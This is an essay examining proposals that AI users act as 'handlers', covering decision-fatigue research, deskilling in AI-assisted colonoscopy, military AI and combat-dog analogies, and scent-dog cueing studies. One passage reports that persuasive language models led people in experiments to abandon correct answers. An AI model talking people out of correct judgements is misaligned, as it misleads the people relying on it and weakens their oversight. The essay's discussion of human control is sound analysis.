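Wood and Rebera do not say how fast judgement runs out, so the following figures are invented. The commander starts a 12-hour shift with 100 points of judgement and recovers 2 an hour. Her ordinary tasks use 10 an hour, and a new threat would use another 5. She could hand over tasks that use 6, but supervising the system would also use some points.

| Situation | Cost per hour | Net loss per hour | Result |
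| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary tasks | 10 | 8 | 4 points left after 12 hours |
| New threat, nothing handed over | 15 | 13 | Supply gone after 7.7 hours |
| New threat, supervision costs 1 | 10 | 8 | 4 points left after 12 hours |
| New threat, supervision costs 2 | 11 | 9 | Supply gone after 11.1 hours |

In general, a supply *S* with hourly recovery *r* lasts for *T* hours if hourly use is no more than *r* + *S*/*T*. Here that limit is 2 + 100/12, or about 10.3. With the new threat and the handover, her own tasks use 9 an hour, which leaves at most 1.3 an hour for supervision. A system that needs more supervision than this saves her some judgement, but not enough to finish the shift.

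### Problems with the rule

A commander who finishes with 4 points has followed the corollary almost perfectly, but any surprise that required more than 4 points would have exhausted her. Airliners carry reserve fuel, and landing with it unused doesn't mean the pilot planned the flight badly. A commander facing an unpredictable enemy has at least as much reason to keep a reserve.

Under the corollary, the verdict on her decision also depends on how the day turned out. Suppose she expects the new threat and hands over the tasks at the start, but the threat never comes. Her remaining tasks use 4 points an hour and supervision uses 1, so she ends the shift with 64 points. By Wood and Rebera's standard she delegated unnecessarily, although delegating may have been a sensible precaution given what she knew that morning.

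Waiting is also risky. If the threat appears after four hours, she has 68 points left. Handing over at once would still leave her with 4 at the end of the shift, as before, but only if the handover itself uses no points. If choosing a system and setting its limits takes 5 points, she runs out just before the end.

Whenever she hands the task over, she supervises the system in her last hours with almost no judgement left, and may miss the moment when she should stop it. She may also hardly know the system, because people learn where a system fails by using it often and seeing the results, and under this rule she would use it mainly in emergencies. She could get that practice in exercises, provided she did not apply the default against use there too.

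The rule works badly when the machine is better than even a well-rested person. Suppose a program misreads 10 scans in every 1,000 and a doctor misreads 200. It would be strange for a hospital to let the doctor read the scans alone because she had slept well. Similarly, a missile may arrive too fast for any human to respond, so even a rested commander needs an automatic interceptor.

Wood and Rebera's exception for systems that clearly improve outcomes could cover both cases. But when they answer the worry about lost skills, they say that people should delegate *only* if they expect their judgement to run out, which rules out the exception. The rule is more plausible with the exception, but then the corollary must be dropped, because a doctor who uses a program for its accuracy has no reason to finish the day exhausted.

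### Whether self-control runs out

The idea that judgement is a limited supply resembles ego depletion, a well-known theory in psychology. Proposed in 1998, the theory holds that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. Hundreds of experiments followed, most of which tired people out with a task lasting only a few minutes.

Large attempts to repeat the effect have mostly failed. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested more than 2,100 people and found a difference of just 0.04 standard deviations between those who had used self-control and those who had not. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the task may not have been tiring enough. In the original version, people got used to crossing out every letter "e" in a text and then had to resist the habit when the rules changed. The replication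 left out the habit-forming stage.

Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tried to meet such objections by having experts on depletion propose the tasks. The study tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. Some did the letter task and then worked on unsolvable puzzles while the researchers timed how long they kept going. Others wrote a story, with or without difficult restrictions, and then answered questions requiring careful estimation. People given the harder and easier versions of the first task differed by 0.06 standard deviations, which was small enough to be due to chance. The data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was the modest effect the researchers had specified.

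That analysis excluded 30% of participants under rules set in advance, for reasons such as making too many errors or using a phone. With everyone included, the difference was 0.08, which was statistically significant but still tiny. The difference seemed larger among people who reported more fatigue.

Longer effort has a clearer effect. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) gave people 30 to 40 minutes of a demanding task that required them to resist looking towards a signal, then tested how well they could hold back a response. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the tired group did worse than the rested group by 0.31 to 0.35 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average tired person did about as well as someone at the 37th percentile of the rested group, which is a real decline but far from a total loss of the ability.

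In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht accepts this result but thinks it shows ordinary fatigue. He argues that it does not support the older findings from brief tasks, and that the leading theories of fatigue are about motivation. According to these theories, tired people are less willing to make an effort, rather than unable to. If so, a commander who has stopped reading routine reports carefully might still concentrate when someone tells her that a missile is on its way.

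Defenders of ego depletion have also moved away from the idea that willpower runs out. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024) says the effect is now well established, but describes a refined theory in which people conserve their energy rather than exhaust it. Neither account supports a meter that falls by a fixed amount with each decision. Both are compatible with the more modest claim that people do worse after long effort, which is all that some of Wood and Rebera's advice requires. But the experiments measured self-control in simple tasks, so they provide little evidence about how well a tired officer can judge whether to attack.

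### Judges before lunch

The most famous evidence from real decisions comes from Israeli parole boards. In 2011, Shai Danziger and colleagues analysed 1,112 rulings and found that prisoners won about 65% of cases at the start of a session and almost none at the end. After a food break, the rate went back to about 65%. Danziger and colleagues cautiously suggested that tired judges took the easy option of refusing parole.

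Critics replied that the order of cases was not random. For example, prisoners without a lawyer usually went last and were less likely to succeed. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained after they took this into account.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that the share of favourable rulings could fall before a break even if judges never got tired. Favourable rulings took an average of 7.4 minutes and unfavourable ones 5.2. In Glöckner's simulation, if a judge had five minutes before a break and avoided starting any case that would take longer, 46% of the cases heading for an unfavourable ruling would still fit, but only 12% of those heading for a favourable one. Since 36% of all cases ended favourably, only about 13% of the cases that fit would end favourably. The judge could decide every case correctly and still seem much harsher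 just before the break.

This explanation works only if judges or their staff have some idea of how long the next case will take, which Danziger and colleagues doubted. Without that foresight, the simulated decline was only about 15%, and it arose because the original analysis left out the last few cases of each session. Glöckner's simulation therefore gives a good reason to think that fatigue had a much smaller effect than the famous figures suggest, though it does not prove that fatigue had no effect.

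In a much larger study, *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022) examined 96,318 hearings in an American city at which judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. After allowing for differences between cases, they found that release rates fell modestly, by about 6 percentage points, in the hours before lunch and before dinner. The rates did not recover after the meals and stayed flat for the rest of each shift. If the judges had been running out of something that food and rest restore, the rates should have risen after each break and then fallen again.

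### Nurses at the end of a shift

Several studies have found that doctors prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics as the day goes on, and that hospital staff clean their hands less often towards the end of a shift. Inzlicht regards these as real effects of fatigue. But patients who come in the evening may differ from those who come in the morning, which could explain some of the change in prescribing, though it less obviously explains the change in handwashing.

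Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, avoided the problem. They studied records of 231,076 calls to a Swedish telephone service where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of the morning shift worked alongside nurses who had just started. The first group had worked for an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while the second had worked for just over half an hour and taken about four. The system assigned calls in a nearly random order, so both groups dealt with the same mix of patients.

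Before they had access to the data, Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would more often give their usual rating for a given type of complaint, and would rate calls as more urgent to be safe. Neither happened to any important degree, and the difference in urgency was 0.05 standard deviations. A second comparison, of calls just before and just after breaks, did not show the predicted effects either. In all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

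In the same records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think this rise probably reflects things like the kinds of calls that come in and the closing of local clinics, but a researcher could easily have attributed it to growing fatigue and reached the opposite conclusion.

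Their study compared nurses' ratings with each other, not with what was wrong with the patients, so it does not show that tired nurses are as accurate as fresh ones. The nurses also had software to guide them through each call, and a shift of six to eight hours is much easier than a battle in which a commander may go without sleep. Still, the study is good evidence against the assumption that a normal day of difficult decisions noticeably changes how professionals decide.

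The rule also requires people to notice when their own judgement is running low, and they may be bad at it. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles and includes interviews with 14 frontline nurses, many of whom were unaware of decision fatigue. A commander could instead use external signs, such as the hours since she last slept or the number of reports waiting for her.

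The waiting reports give her a better reason to hand something over. When a second front opens, her immediate trouble is that decisions arrive faster than she can make them. If she can deal with 12 reports an hour and 15 come in, she falls behind from the first hour, however rested she is. The evidence against depletion doesn't count against this kind of overload. But overload calls for a different rule, one that allows her to finish the day fresh. She hands tasks over when the workload exceeds what a person can handle at once, and takes them back when it falls.

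### Whether using AI wears away skills

A person who hands a task over to a machine gets less practice at it and could lose the skill, which is called deskilling. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and a program can mark possible growths on the screen. Doctors who find adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in more of their patients have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer, so a fall in this detection rate matters.

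In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported such a fall at four centres in Poland. They looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI, in the three months before each centre introduced it and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls the result an early signal. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

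Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did not find the same thing in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 mm or more. Norway uses this measure as a stand-in for the adenoma rate.

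| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. Individually, six doctors did worse, five did better and two did about the same.

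The trial was too small to rule out some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with any change between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and about 17 months of extra practice between the first and last phases could have hidden a loss. So the Norwegian evidence against deskilling, like the Polish evidence for it, is weaker than it may first appear.

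The two studies also tested different things. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when Pedersen and colleagues measured their skill again, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade after people stop using AI. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, although the doctors' growing experience could again have hidden a loss of skill.

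None of these studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. A randomised trial could follow both groups for a year or more and then test everyone unaided, which would separate the effect of AI from those of ordinary learning and changes in patients.

### People who have yet to learn

Beginners face a different danger, since they may never acquire the skill. In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) argue that people increasingly guide and check AI's work, which requires good judgement. But AI may take over the entry-level jobs where people used to develop that judgement. They propose apprenticeships in which beginners use AI under the guidance of human mentors, so that it helps them gain experience instead of replacing it.

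There is a little evidence that this can work. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors trained with AI and doctors trained conventionally. They report that training with AI improved the quality of later colonoscopies. But they looked back at the records of only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily account for the result.

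Wood and Rebera's rule creates a problem for beginners. Suppose a novice uses 15 points an hour on the ordinary tasks for which the veteran uses 10. The novice runs out before the eighth hour of an ordinary day and has to hand something over, while the veteran can finish the shift unaided. Beginners would therefore get the least practice, even though they need it most. Wood and Rebera also say that people who lack experience should, if possible, put off using opaque systems until they have more. That would protect their training, but somebody else would have to take on part of their workload, and nobody is available to do that in the commander's example.

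### Whether sparing use protects skills

Wood and Rebera's reply to the worry about deskilling assumes that people are seldom overloaded. A commander who hands over target analysis on one day in ten still practises it on the other nine. If she is overloaded every day, she may never practise it, because she will usually turn first to the system that saves her the most judgement.

The Polish study is a further reason for caution. Its doctors still performed many colonoscopies without AI, so if AI caused the fall in detection, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it. But those doctors used AI routinely, and Wood and Rebera have much rarer use in mind. Testing their reply would require comparing people who use a system every day, people who use it only when overloaded and people who never use it.

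Using an AI system sparingly can also harm the people it would have helped. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in about eight more patients per 100 when they had AI. Withholding it to keep them in practice would mean missing some of those polyps. The experienced doctors gained nothing measurable from it, so they could work unaided with little or no harm to their patients. A hospital could therefore give the program mainly to its newer doctors, schedule some sessions without it supervised by a senior colleague, and keep a separate record of what each doctor finds unaided.

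## The argument for treating users as handlers

A hospital that gives a diagnostic program to some doctors and withholds it from others is treating the program as equipment. Wood thinks this is risky when a system is opaque and its mistakes can kill people, and that its users should see themselves as handlers, much like soldiers who handle combat dogs. A handler trains with the dog, decides when to let it act and is responsible for what it does, without knowing exactly what it is thinking.

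The proposal is meant for professionals in fields such as medicine and, above all, war, where people must often make life-and-death decisions quickly. Wood accepts that users of systems that can do little harm, such as spelling checkers, need only simple guidelines.

### Why "user" and "deployer" mislead

Wood objects to the word "user" because it suggests that people can know what an opaque AI system will do, as carpenters know what a hammer will do when it hits a nail. Someone who thinks of the system this way may see no need to learn how it tends to behave or to watch for signs of trouble.

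The case against "deployer" is less clear. In 2024 Wood still found the word acceptable, though not as good as "handler". One problem may be that deploying is a single act. An officer can deploy a weapon without having seen it in training or taking any interest in it once it comes back.

Uncertainty about what a system will do is not enough to make somebody a handler. Wood discusses an example from a United Nations report, in which a drone maps a network of tunnels by itself. Nobody can say beforehand what the drone will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. The same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels, or of a drone that follows a few fixed rules. The case for a handler depends instead on whether anyone can predict what the drone would do if it came to, say, a flooded passage. An engineer can look up the answer if the drone follows fixed rules, but if the system is opaque,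 somebody has to learn it from experience. Wood expects a handler to have this knowledge.

Such knowledge may not carry over from one system to another. In the 2024 article, Wood therefore wanted each combat system, or each small group of linked systems, to have a dedicated handler. Wood feared that built-in explanations would lead armies to treat operators as interchangeable, assuming that anyone trained on one system could read the explanations of another.

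Wood also cites a disaster from 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood argues that the causes were the crew's overconfidence in the ship's advanced combat system, the system's poor interface and bad cooperation between combat units, not opacity. The case is good evidence that people can misuse a system even when it is not a black box. It is weaker evidence for treating users as handlers, because the crew were trained operators using their own ship's equipment and still made the mistake.

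### Child soldiers and centaurs

Before Wood, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2018) also looked for something that autonomous weapons resemble. Her *Limits of Analogy* considers whether existing law could treat them as ordinary weapons or as soldiers. The law of weapons has no settled way to review a system that acts independently or keeps learning in the field. The law for soldiers relies on training and punishment, but training depends on the trainee having common sense and a basic morality, and the threat of punishment cannot deter a machine.

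Crootof then turns to child soldiers and animals. Both can act on their own and surprise the people in charge of them, and neither can be guilty of a war crime under international law.

Wood rejects the comparison of autonomous weapons with child soldiers for two reasons. Using child soldiers is a grave wrong, so the comparison makes autonomous weapons look wrong before anybody has examined them. Children in the terror of war are also too unpredictable to be the standard for a weapon. A weapon that behaved so erratically would be illegal, since the law of war requires soldiers to be able to control a weapon's effects. Just Security's *Weapon, Combatant, Child, Animal*, a summary of Crootof's argument, makes a more basic objection. The law bans the use of child soldiers to protect the children, and a weapon needs no such protection. This seems the best of the three objections, because it would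 apply even if the child were calm, obedient and predictable.

The other comparison is with the centaur, which is half human and half horse. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) describes "centaur warfighting" as combining machine precision with human awareness of the situation. Wood grants that the idea has helped armies to combine people with machines. However, a centaur has a single will, so the image hides the possibility that the machine will do something its human partner never intended. It also suggests the wrong kind of trust, because people trust their own legs differently from the way they trust a horse.

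The centaur still suits some systems well. A pilot whose helmet display highlights nearby aircraft makes every decision herself, and the display does little more than extend her eyesight. Wood's objection is stronger when a system acts while nobody is watching or faster than anyone could follow.

Wood (2025) also argues, in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, that people can keep control of autonomous systems, and responsibility for them, by using them to extend their own will. This sounds closer to the centaur, but it can be consistent with the handler view if "extending" their will means choosing the goal. A shepherd who sends a dog to bring in the sheep has chosen the goal, and the dog works out how to get round the flock.

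### What dogs and AI systems have in common

Wood first compares animals' bodies with the hardware of AI systems. A Labrador and a crow are both intelligent and trainable, but they cannot do the same jobs, because the crow has wings and the Labrador has strong jaws and four legs. Hardware limits AI systems in a similar way. A drone with only an ordinary camera will not find a person in complete darkness, however good its software is.

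Training then shapes what an animal does with its body. A Labrador trained for hunting will bolt after whatever its handler tells it to fetch, with little regard for what is in the way. A Labrador trained to guide a blind person will fetch the object carefully, keeping the person safe. Both dogs complete the task, so anyone who checks only whether the object arrives will miss the difference. Similarly, someone who checks only whether two drones find every target in a test could miss that one of them flies dangerously low over houses.

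Wood also applies the comparison to familiarity. An animal psychologist, Wood thinks, may know far more than a dog's owner about why dogs behave as they do, yet be worse at predicting what that particular dog will do next. But familiarity is not enough without some technical knowledge, Wood adds, since devoted owners can misread their pets. A handler of an AI system therefore needs the regular operator's knowledge of the system and some of the engineer's.

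Finally, a well-trained dog can still act against its handler's wishes. Wood separates behaviour that nobody expected from "predictable misbehavior", which the handler can see coming, such as Buddy's hunt for food. Handlers of AI systems can probably help most with predictable misbehaviour, because familiarity with a system protects much less against failures it has never shown before.

According to Just Security, animals may be the best of the comparisons that Crootof considers. During the Second World War, armies trained dogs to carry explosives under enemy tanks. Crootof still finds the comparison inadequate, partly because there is hardly any law about animals in combat to apply to machines. This lack of precedent is a serious problem for a lawyer but a small one for Wood, who wants to improve how people work with machines.

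Crootof's other objection affects Wood's argument more. An autonomous weapon may be a network of machines, or a computer virus with no body. The US Navy's LOCUST system can launch up to thirty small drones that communicate with each other as they fly. Their handler would have to learn how the swarm behaves, which may be quite different from how any one drone behaves, and the comparison with dogs offers little guidance on that.

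### The handler's work at each stage

Wood follows an AI system through four stages and gives the handler a role in each. At the design stage, the handler's needs should influence what the system shows. Information that handlers can understand may help them find mistakes before any harm occurs, though Wood does not think they need to know every step behind an output.

Some evidence suggests that explanations help the people making decisions more than Wood (2024) allowed in arguing that they mainly benefit engineers. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel made combat decisions with a replica of a real AI targeting system. They tended to be too reluctant to follow its recommendations, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Explanations reduced this reluctance and led them to evaluate the recommendations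 more thoughtfully. It would still be important to know whether they became better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, since an army does not want its soldiers to become more willing to carry out a mistaken strike.

Training is the most distinctive part of the proposal. Wood complains that discussions of human-machine teams usually begin with a finished system, as if an army could buy one like a trained dog and expect it to obey. Wood wants handlers to learn what data the system trains on, see the mistakes it makes and find out how engineers correct them. Handlers should also try to trick or "break" it. They might show a recognition system soldiers lying in snow, rifles wrapped in cloth and people carrying umbrellas. Wood thinks this would teach handlers where the system's limits are, and that it may fail in any environment unlike those it trained in.

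Training a neural network is less like training a dog than the comparison suggests. A dog learns from its handler over months of shared work, but someone who watched a network adjust its weights would learn almost nothing. The handler can learn from the tests people run between rounds of training and the mistakes they find.

When engineers repair the faults that handlers find by breaking a system, the handlers' experience becomes a poorer guide to the faults that remain. Suppose a system fails in 40 different ways. The handlers discover 30 of these, and the engineers repair 24. The system now fails in 16 ways, and the handlers know about only six of them. They knew 75% of its weaknesses before the repairs and know 38% afterwards. The system is much safer than it was, but the handlers need to try to break each repaired version too, and to keep checking the old faults, since repairs do not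 always work.

In *deployment*, the handler decides when it is safe and lawful to "take off the leash". An officer may order a strike, but in Wood's account the handler judges whether the system can carry it out within the laws of war, and stops the strike if it cannot. If the weapon will be out of contact, the handler must make this judgement entirely before launch. Wood also holds the handler responsible for the system's mistakes, as a dog handler is for a dog's. This would be fair only if the handler really has the power to refuse, because a handler whose refusal is overruled by a senior officer has no control over the weapon.

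*After deployment*, handlers should help to write the reports, diagnose faults and plan repairs. Wood expects them to speed this work up, because they know how the system normally behaves. They should also have a say in any retraining, since they will have to answer for the result. The best reason to include them, which Wood also gives, may be that they need to know what has changed. The experiments with updates showed that people who rely on an outdated understanding of where a system fails can do worse with a better version.

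All of this takes a lot of people's time, and in 2023 the United States announced plans for thousands of new autonomous systems within two years. Software makes part of the work easier, because somebody who knows one copy of a program knows a good deal about every other copy with the same version and similar hardware, whereas a handler has to get to know each dog separately. A handler still cannot watch a thousand copies at once, so an army could reduce the time spent on training much more easily than the time spent on supervision.

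### Where machines differ from dogs

Shared software is also the first danger in Wood's list of differences between dogs and networked systems. Unlike a dog's mistake, a fault in a networked system can spread across a whole fleet. Wood concludes that people must keep such systems under much closer control than they would a dog.

Dogs and machines also go wrong for different reasons. If a dog bites someone during a firework display, the fireworks are probably the cause. But a recognition system that misidentifies someone during the display may have a gap in its training data that will lead to mistakes in many other places. Handlers should therefore be slower to excuse a single mistake by a machine than one by a dog.

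Another difference is that armies want to be able to lose machines. One purpose of a military robot is to take risks in place of a person, and a factory can replace it with an identical one. Soldiers may find such losses hard to accept. Wood repeats two news stories from 2009 about bomb-disposal teams. In one, a soldier came to the repair shop in tears, carrying a robot called Scooby-Doo, and asked the staff to fix it. In the other, a soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot, which defeats the purpose of using robots to keep soldiers out of danger. These are only anecdotes, but they concern machines much simpler than those armies are now developing.

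Wood's remedy is to have handlers bond with the program instead of the machine that carries it. The army could move the program into a new drone before each mission, so that the handler would keep the same partner even if the drone were lost. This would probably help when a drone is shot down, but it would not help when the army wants to replace the program with a better one. A handler who has grown fond of the old program may be slow to admit its faults.

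Working with a system through training, combat and repair is likely to create the attachment that handlers are supposed to avoid. Wood acknowledges this tension and does not expect anyone to resolve it permanently, and even welcomes "enduring camaraderie" as a source of stronger teams. But the argument for handlers depends on their knowing how the system behaves, and people can know that without being fond of it. Mechanics, for example, learn to recognise the sound of a failing engine and are still willing to scrap it. An army could therefore keep the shared training without the camaraderie.

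The last difference is sincerity, which Wood finds in dogs but doubts that an AI system could have. In this respect, a human-machine team would have a weaker foundation than a human-dog team. That weakness might also make the team safer if it kept handlers from assuming that the machine meant well.

Wood also worries that, because most people like dogs, describing weapons as if they were dogs could lead the public to trust the weapons more than they should and examine them less closely. Wood hopes that the familiarity of dogs will help the public accept human-machine teams, but leaves both possibilities to future research.

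### Teammate or tool

Wood goes beyond the word "handler" and argues that people should see AI systems as collaborators. According to *Trusted Partners*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the US military similarly wants intelligent machines to be trusted partners as well as tools.

Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson argue against this way of talking. According to CASSIS's *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), they think collaborators must have similar status, as agents who can act intentionally or bear moral responsibility in comparable ways. A machine may have much freedom in how it pursues a goal, but a person always chooses the goal, and that person's interests may differ from those of the people who work with the machine. An AI "co-worker" usually belongs to the employer, so it is closer to the employer's capital than to a colleague.

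The point about interests matters in practice. Suppose a hospital buys a scheduling program and sets it to keep beds full. A nurse who thinks of the program as a colleague may assume that it shares her concern for patients who need longer to recover. She would judge its suggestions better if she asked who chose its goal. Sarkar (2023) also objects that talk of collaboration gives AI credit for work done by the people behind it, many of them poorly treated workers in the Global South. Sarkar thinks calling AI a tool is more accurate and fairer.

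In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from *Human-Centered AI*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman writes mainly about design. Shneiderman argues that engineers who picture a machine as a teammate tend to copy human abilities and neglect what computers do better. One team built a rescue robot that sent text messages describing its camera's view, when the operators could have learned more, and faster, from the video. Shneiderman prefers the terms "supertools" and "tele-bots", meaning devices that people control from a distance. One example is the da Vinci surgical robot, whose instruments a surgeon guides from a console. Shneiderman also insists that only people can be responsible for what machines do.

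Wood can accept much of this, agreeing that people are responsible and that machines are not agents, "at least, not yet". Wood claims only that handlers should *view* a system as a collaborator, whatever it really is, because this will make them treat it with respect and care. Conradie, Kempt and colleagues (2025), in *Collectives in cases of human-machine interaction*, go a little further, arguing that a person and a machine that is not an agent can still form a group that matters morally if they interact closely enough.

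It is odd, though, to ask handlers to understand that a system is not an agent and also to view it as one. Wood's reason is that treating an unpredictable system like a hammer would be dangerous. This is true, but people can be careful with a system without seeing it as a teammate. Those who work with chainsaws or explosives take great care because they know these can injure them in an instant. Calling a system a teammate could even make people less careful, since we tend to give teammates the benefit of the doubt.

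Shneiderman's term "tele-bot" fits badly when nobody is directly controlling the machine. He counts the Mars rovers as tele-bots, yet they detect and avoid obstacles by themselves, millions of miles from their operators. The operators set the goals, learn what the rovers can cope with and decide how much to leave to them, which Wood would probably call handling.

The two sides therefore disagree less about what people should do than about what to call it. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, find the debate between "tool" and "teammate" sterile and propose "sidekick" instead. The choice of word could still affect how people behave. Researchers could measure this by giving the same system to different groups under different names and counting the mistakes each group catches. Until somebody shows that "collaborator" helps, "handler" seems the better word, because it conveys that the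 system may act independently and that people are in charge of it, without suggesting that it is their equal.

### Handling a general-purpose model

Wood has specialised military systems in mind, and mentions large language models as an example of lower-impact systems for which guidelines may be enough. But how much harm a language model can do depends on the task, and the same model can write a party invitation or summarise a patient's medical history. Professionals who give it serious work therefore have the same reasons to become handlers as soldiers do, although they are in a much worse position to do it.

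Companies train their AI models before users see them, and users usually cannot inspect the training data or watch the early mistakes. Wood argues that handlers must be present throughout training, which would exclude almost everyone outside these companies. That seems too strict. Someone who buys a trained dog cannot expect it to obey at once, but can still get to know it, and the most useful exercise Wood recommends does not require being there from the beginning. A law firm can try to make a finished model fail by giving it old cases with misleading details and checking which ones it gets wrong.

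| Stage | Handler of a combat system | Professional using a general-purpose model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Tells engineers what the system should show | Chooses a model, writes its standing instructions and limits what it can access |
| Training | Studies the data and mistakes, and tries to break the system | Tries to break the finished model on old cases |
| Deployment | Decides when to let the system act | Decides which tasks to give it and which actions need approval |
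| Afterwards | Joins in repairs and has a say in retraining | Records failures, changes the instructions and tests each new version |

A general-purpose model also does far more things than a dog. A lawyer who has spent a year checking a model's contract summaries knows how it tends to handle contracts. She may know very little about how it handles tax questions, although it will answer them just as fluently. The "dedicated handler" would have to specialise in a particular kind of work, and a large firm might need several for one model.

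Companies often replace their models within months. For the customer, this is like arriving at the kennel to find a different dog wearing the same collar. If the firm has kept 300 old cases with known answers, though, it can run the new version through all of them in an afternoon, much faster than anyone could test a new dog. The lawyer's feel for the old version may be out of date, but her collection of difficult cases is still useful, and she can pass it on to a colleague.

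The hardest problem is that the model may know more than its handler. An explosives dog also detects things its handler cannot, so this alone does not make the comparison fail. But the dog is superior only in its sense of smell, and its handler can have somebody open the suitcase. A model may be better than the lawyer at the legal reasoning she would use to check it. If it gives her an argument she cannot follow, she may know from experience that it is usually right about such things but be unable to tell whether it is right this time.

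Language models, unlike dogs, can also be very persuasive, and in the experiments their arguments led people to abandon correct answers. A handler who decides each time whether to let the model act may be talked into it when the stakes are highest, so it is safer to set some limits beforehand. For example, a firm can allow a model to draft payments but not send them, and require a second person to check the account number against a record that the model cannot alter. This protects the firm's money from one kind of mistake even if the model can answer far more questions about banking than anyone who works there.

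## What working-dog teams show about handling

A police officer who searches a car because a dog sat down beside it is relying on an opaque system. The officer cannot follow how the dog picks out one smell among hundreds, or ask it to explain. If AI users should behave like handlers, then how well dogs and handlers work together matters, and researchers and courts have examined this closely.

### Alerts in empty rooms

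In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) had 18 certified teams each search four rooms in a church twice. The dogs were trained to detect drugs, explosives or both. None of the rooms contained a target scent, so every alert was false, but the researchers told the handlers that each room might contain up to three of their target scents and that a sheet of red paper would mark a scent in two of the rooms. Two rooms, one with the paper and one without, contained sausages and a new tennis ball to attract the dogs' interest.

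The handlers reported 225 alerts in 144 searches, and only 21 searches correctly ended without one. The paper seems to have mattered more than the sausages. Teams reported no alerts in 15 of the 72 searches in rooms without paper, but in only 6 of the 72 in rooms with it. For the sausages, the figures were 11 in rooms without them and 10 in rooms with them. Most searches in rooms with paper included an alert at the paper itself.

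The total of 225 alerts is weaker evidence about the effect of handlers' beliefs than it looks, because all the handlers had reason to expect a scent in any room. We don't know how many alerts they would have reported if they had expected nothing. Ensminger and Papet (2011), in *Cueing and Probable Cause*, also point out that the experimenter carried bags of marijuana and gunpowder into every room at the start of the day, which may have left traces the dogs could smell. Stray scent would not explain why alerts clustered at the paper, which the experimenter had kept apart from the drugs. But the average number of alerts was about the same with and without paper, so the paper seems mainly to have changed where handlers reported them.

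DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, gave handlers a much weaker hint. Twenty professional teams and 39 sport teams searched three areas, the last of which was empty. About half the handlers knew that there were exactly two scents to find, and the rest did not. The two groups had similar false alert rates in the empty area. This result does not refute Lit and colleagues, because nobody had told these handlers where a scent was, and both groups later reported similar expectations about the last area.

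The professionals' overall performance was unimpressive. In the empty area, 40% of them called a false alert, and they found the hidden scent only 50% of the time in the first area and 65% in the second.

### Cueing and misreporting

The false alerts in the church could have happened in two ways. A handler who expects a scent may slow down or stare at a cupboard, and the dog may respond by alerting. This is called cueing, and its most famous case is Clever Hans, a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to tiny movements by the people watching. Alternatively, the dog may not alert at all, but the handler reports an alert because they misread the dog or were so sure of the scent that the dog's behaviour hardly mattered.

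Lit and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart because their observers recorded the handlers' calls without judging what the dogs did, and nobody filmed the searches. According to UC Davis Health (2011), Lit, a former dog handler, wanted the study repeated with video and stressed that the results do not mean such teams cannot do their job.

Misreporting and cueing need different remedies. In a Nebraska case that Ensminger and Papet discuss, a trooper testified that his dog Robbie had alerted to a car by sniffing harder in certain places, a sign that perhaps only someone who knew Robbie would recognise. Robbie was trained to alert by scratching, and he had not scratched. The court rejected the evidence because it wanted a signal that other people could observe. A rule like this, together with a camera, makes misreporting harder but does little about cueing, since a cued dog may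 still scratch convincingly. To prevent cueing, the handler must not know where the scent is supposed to be.

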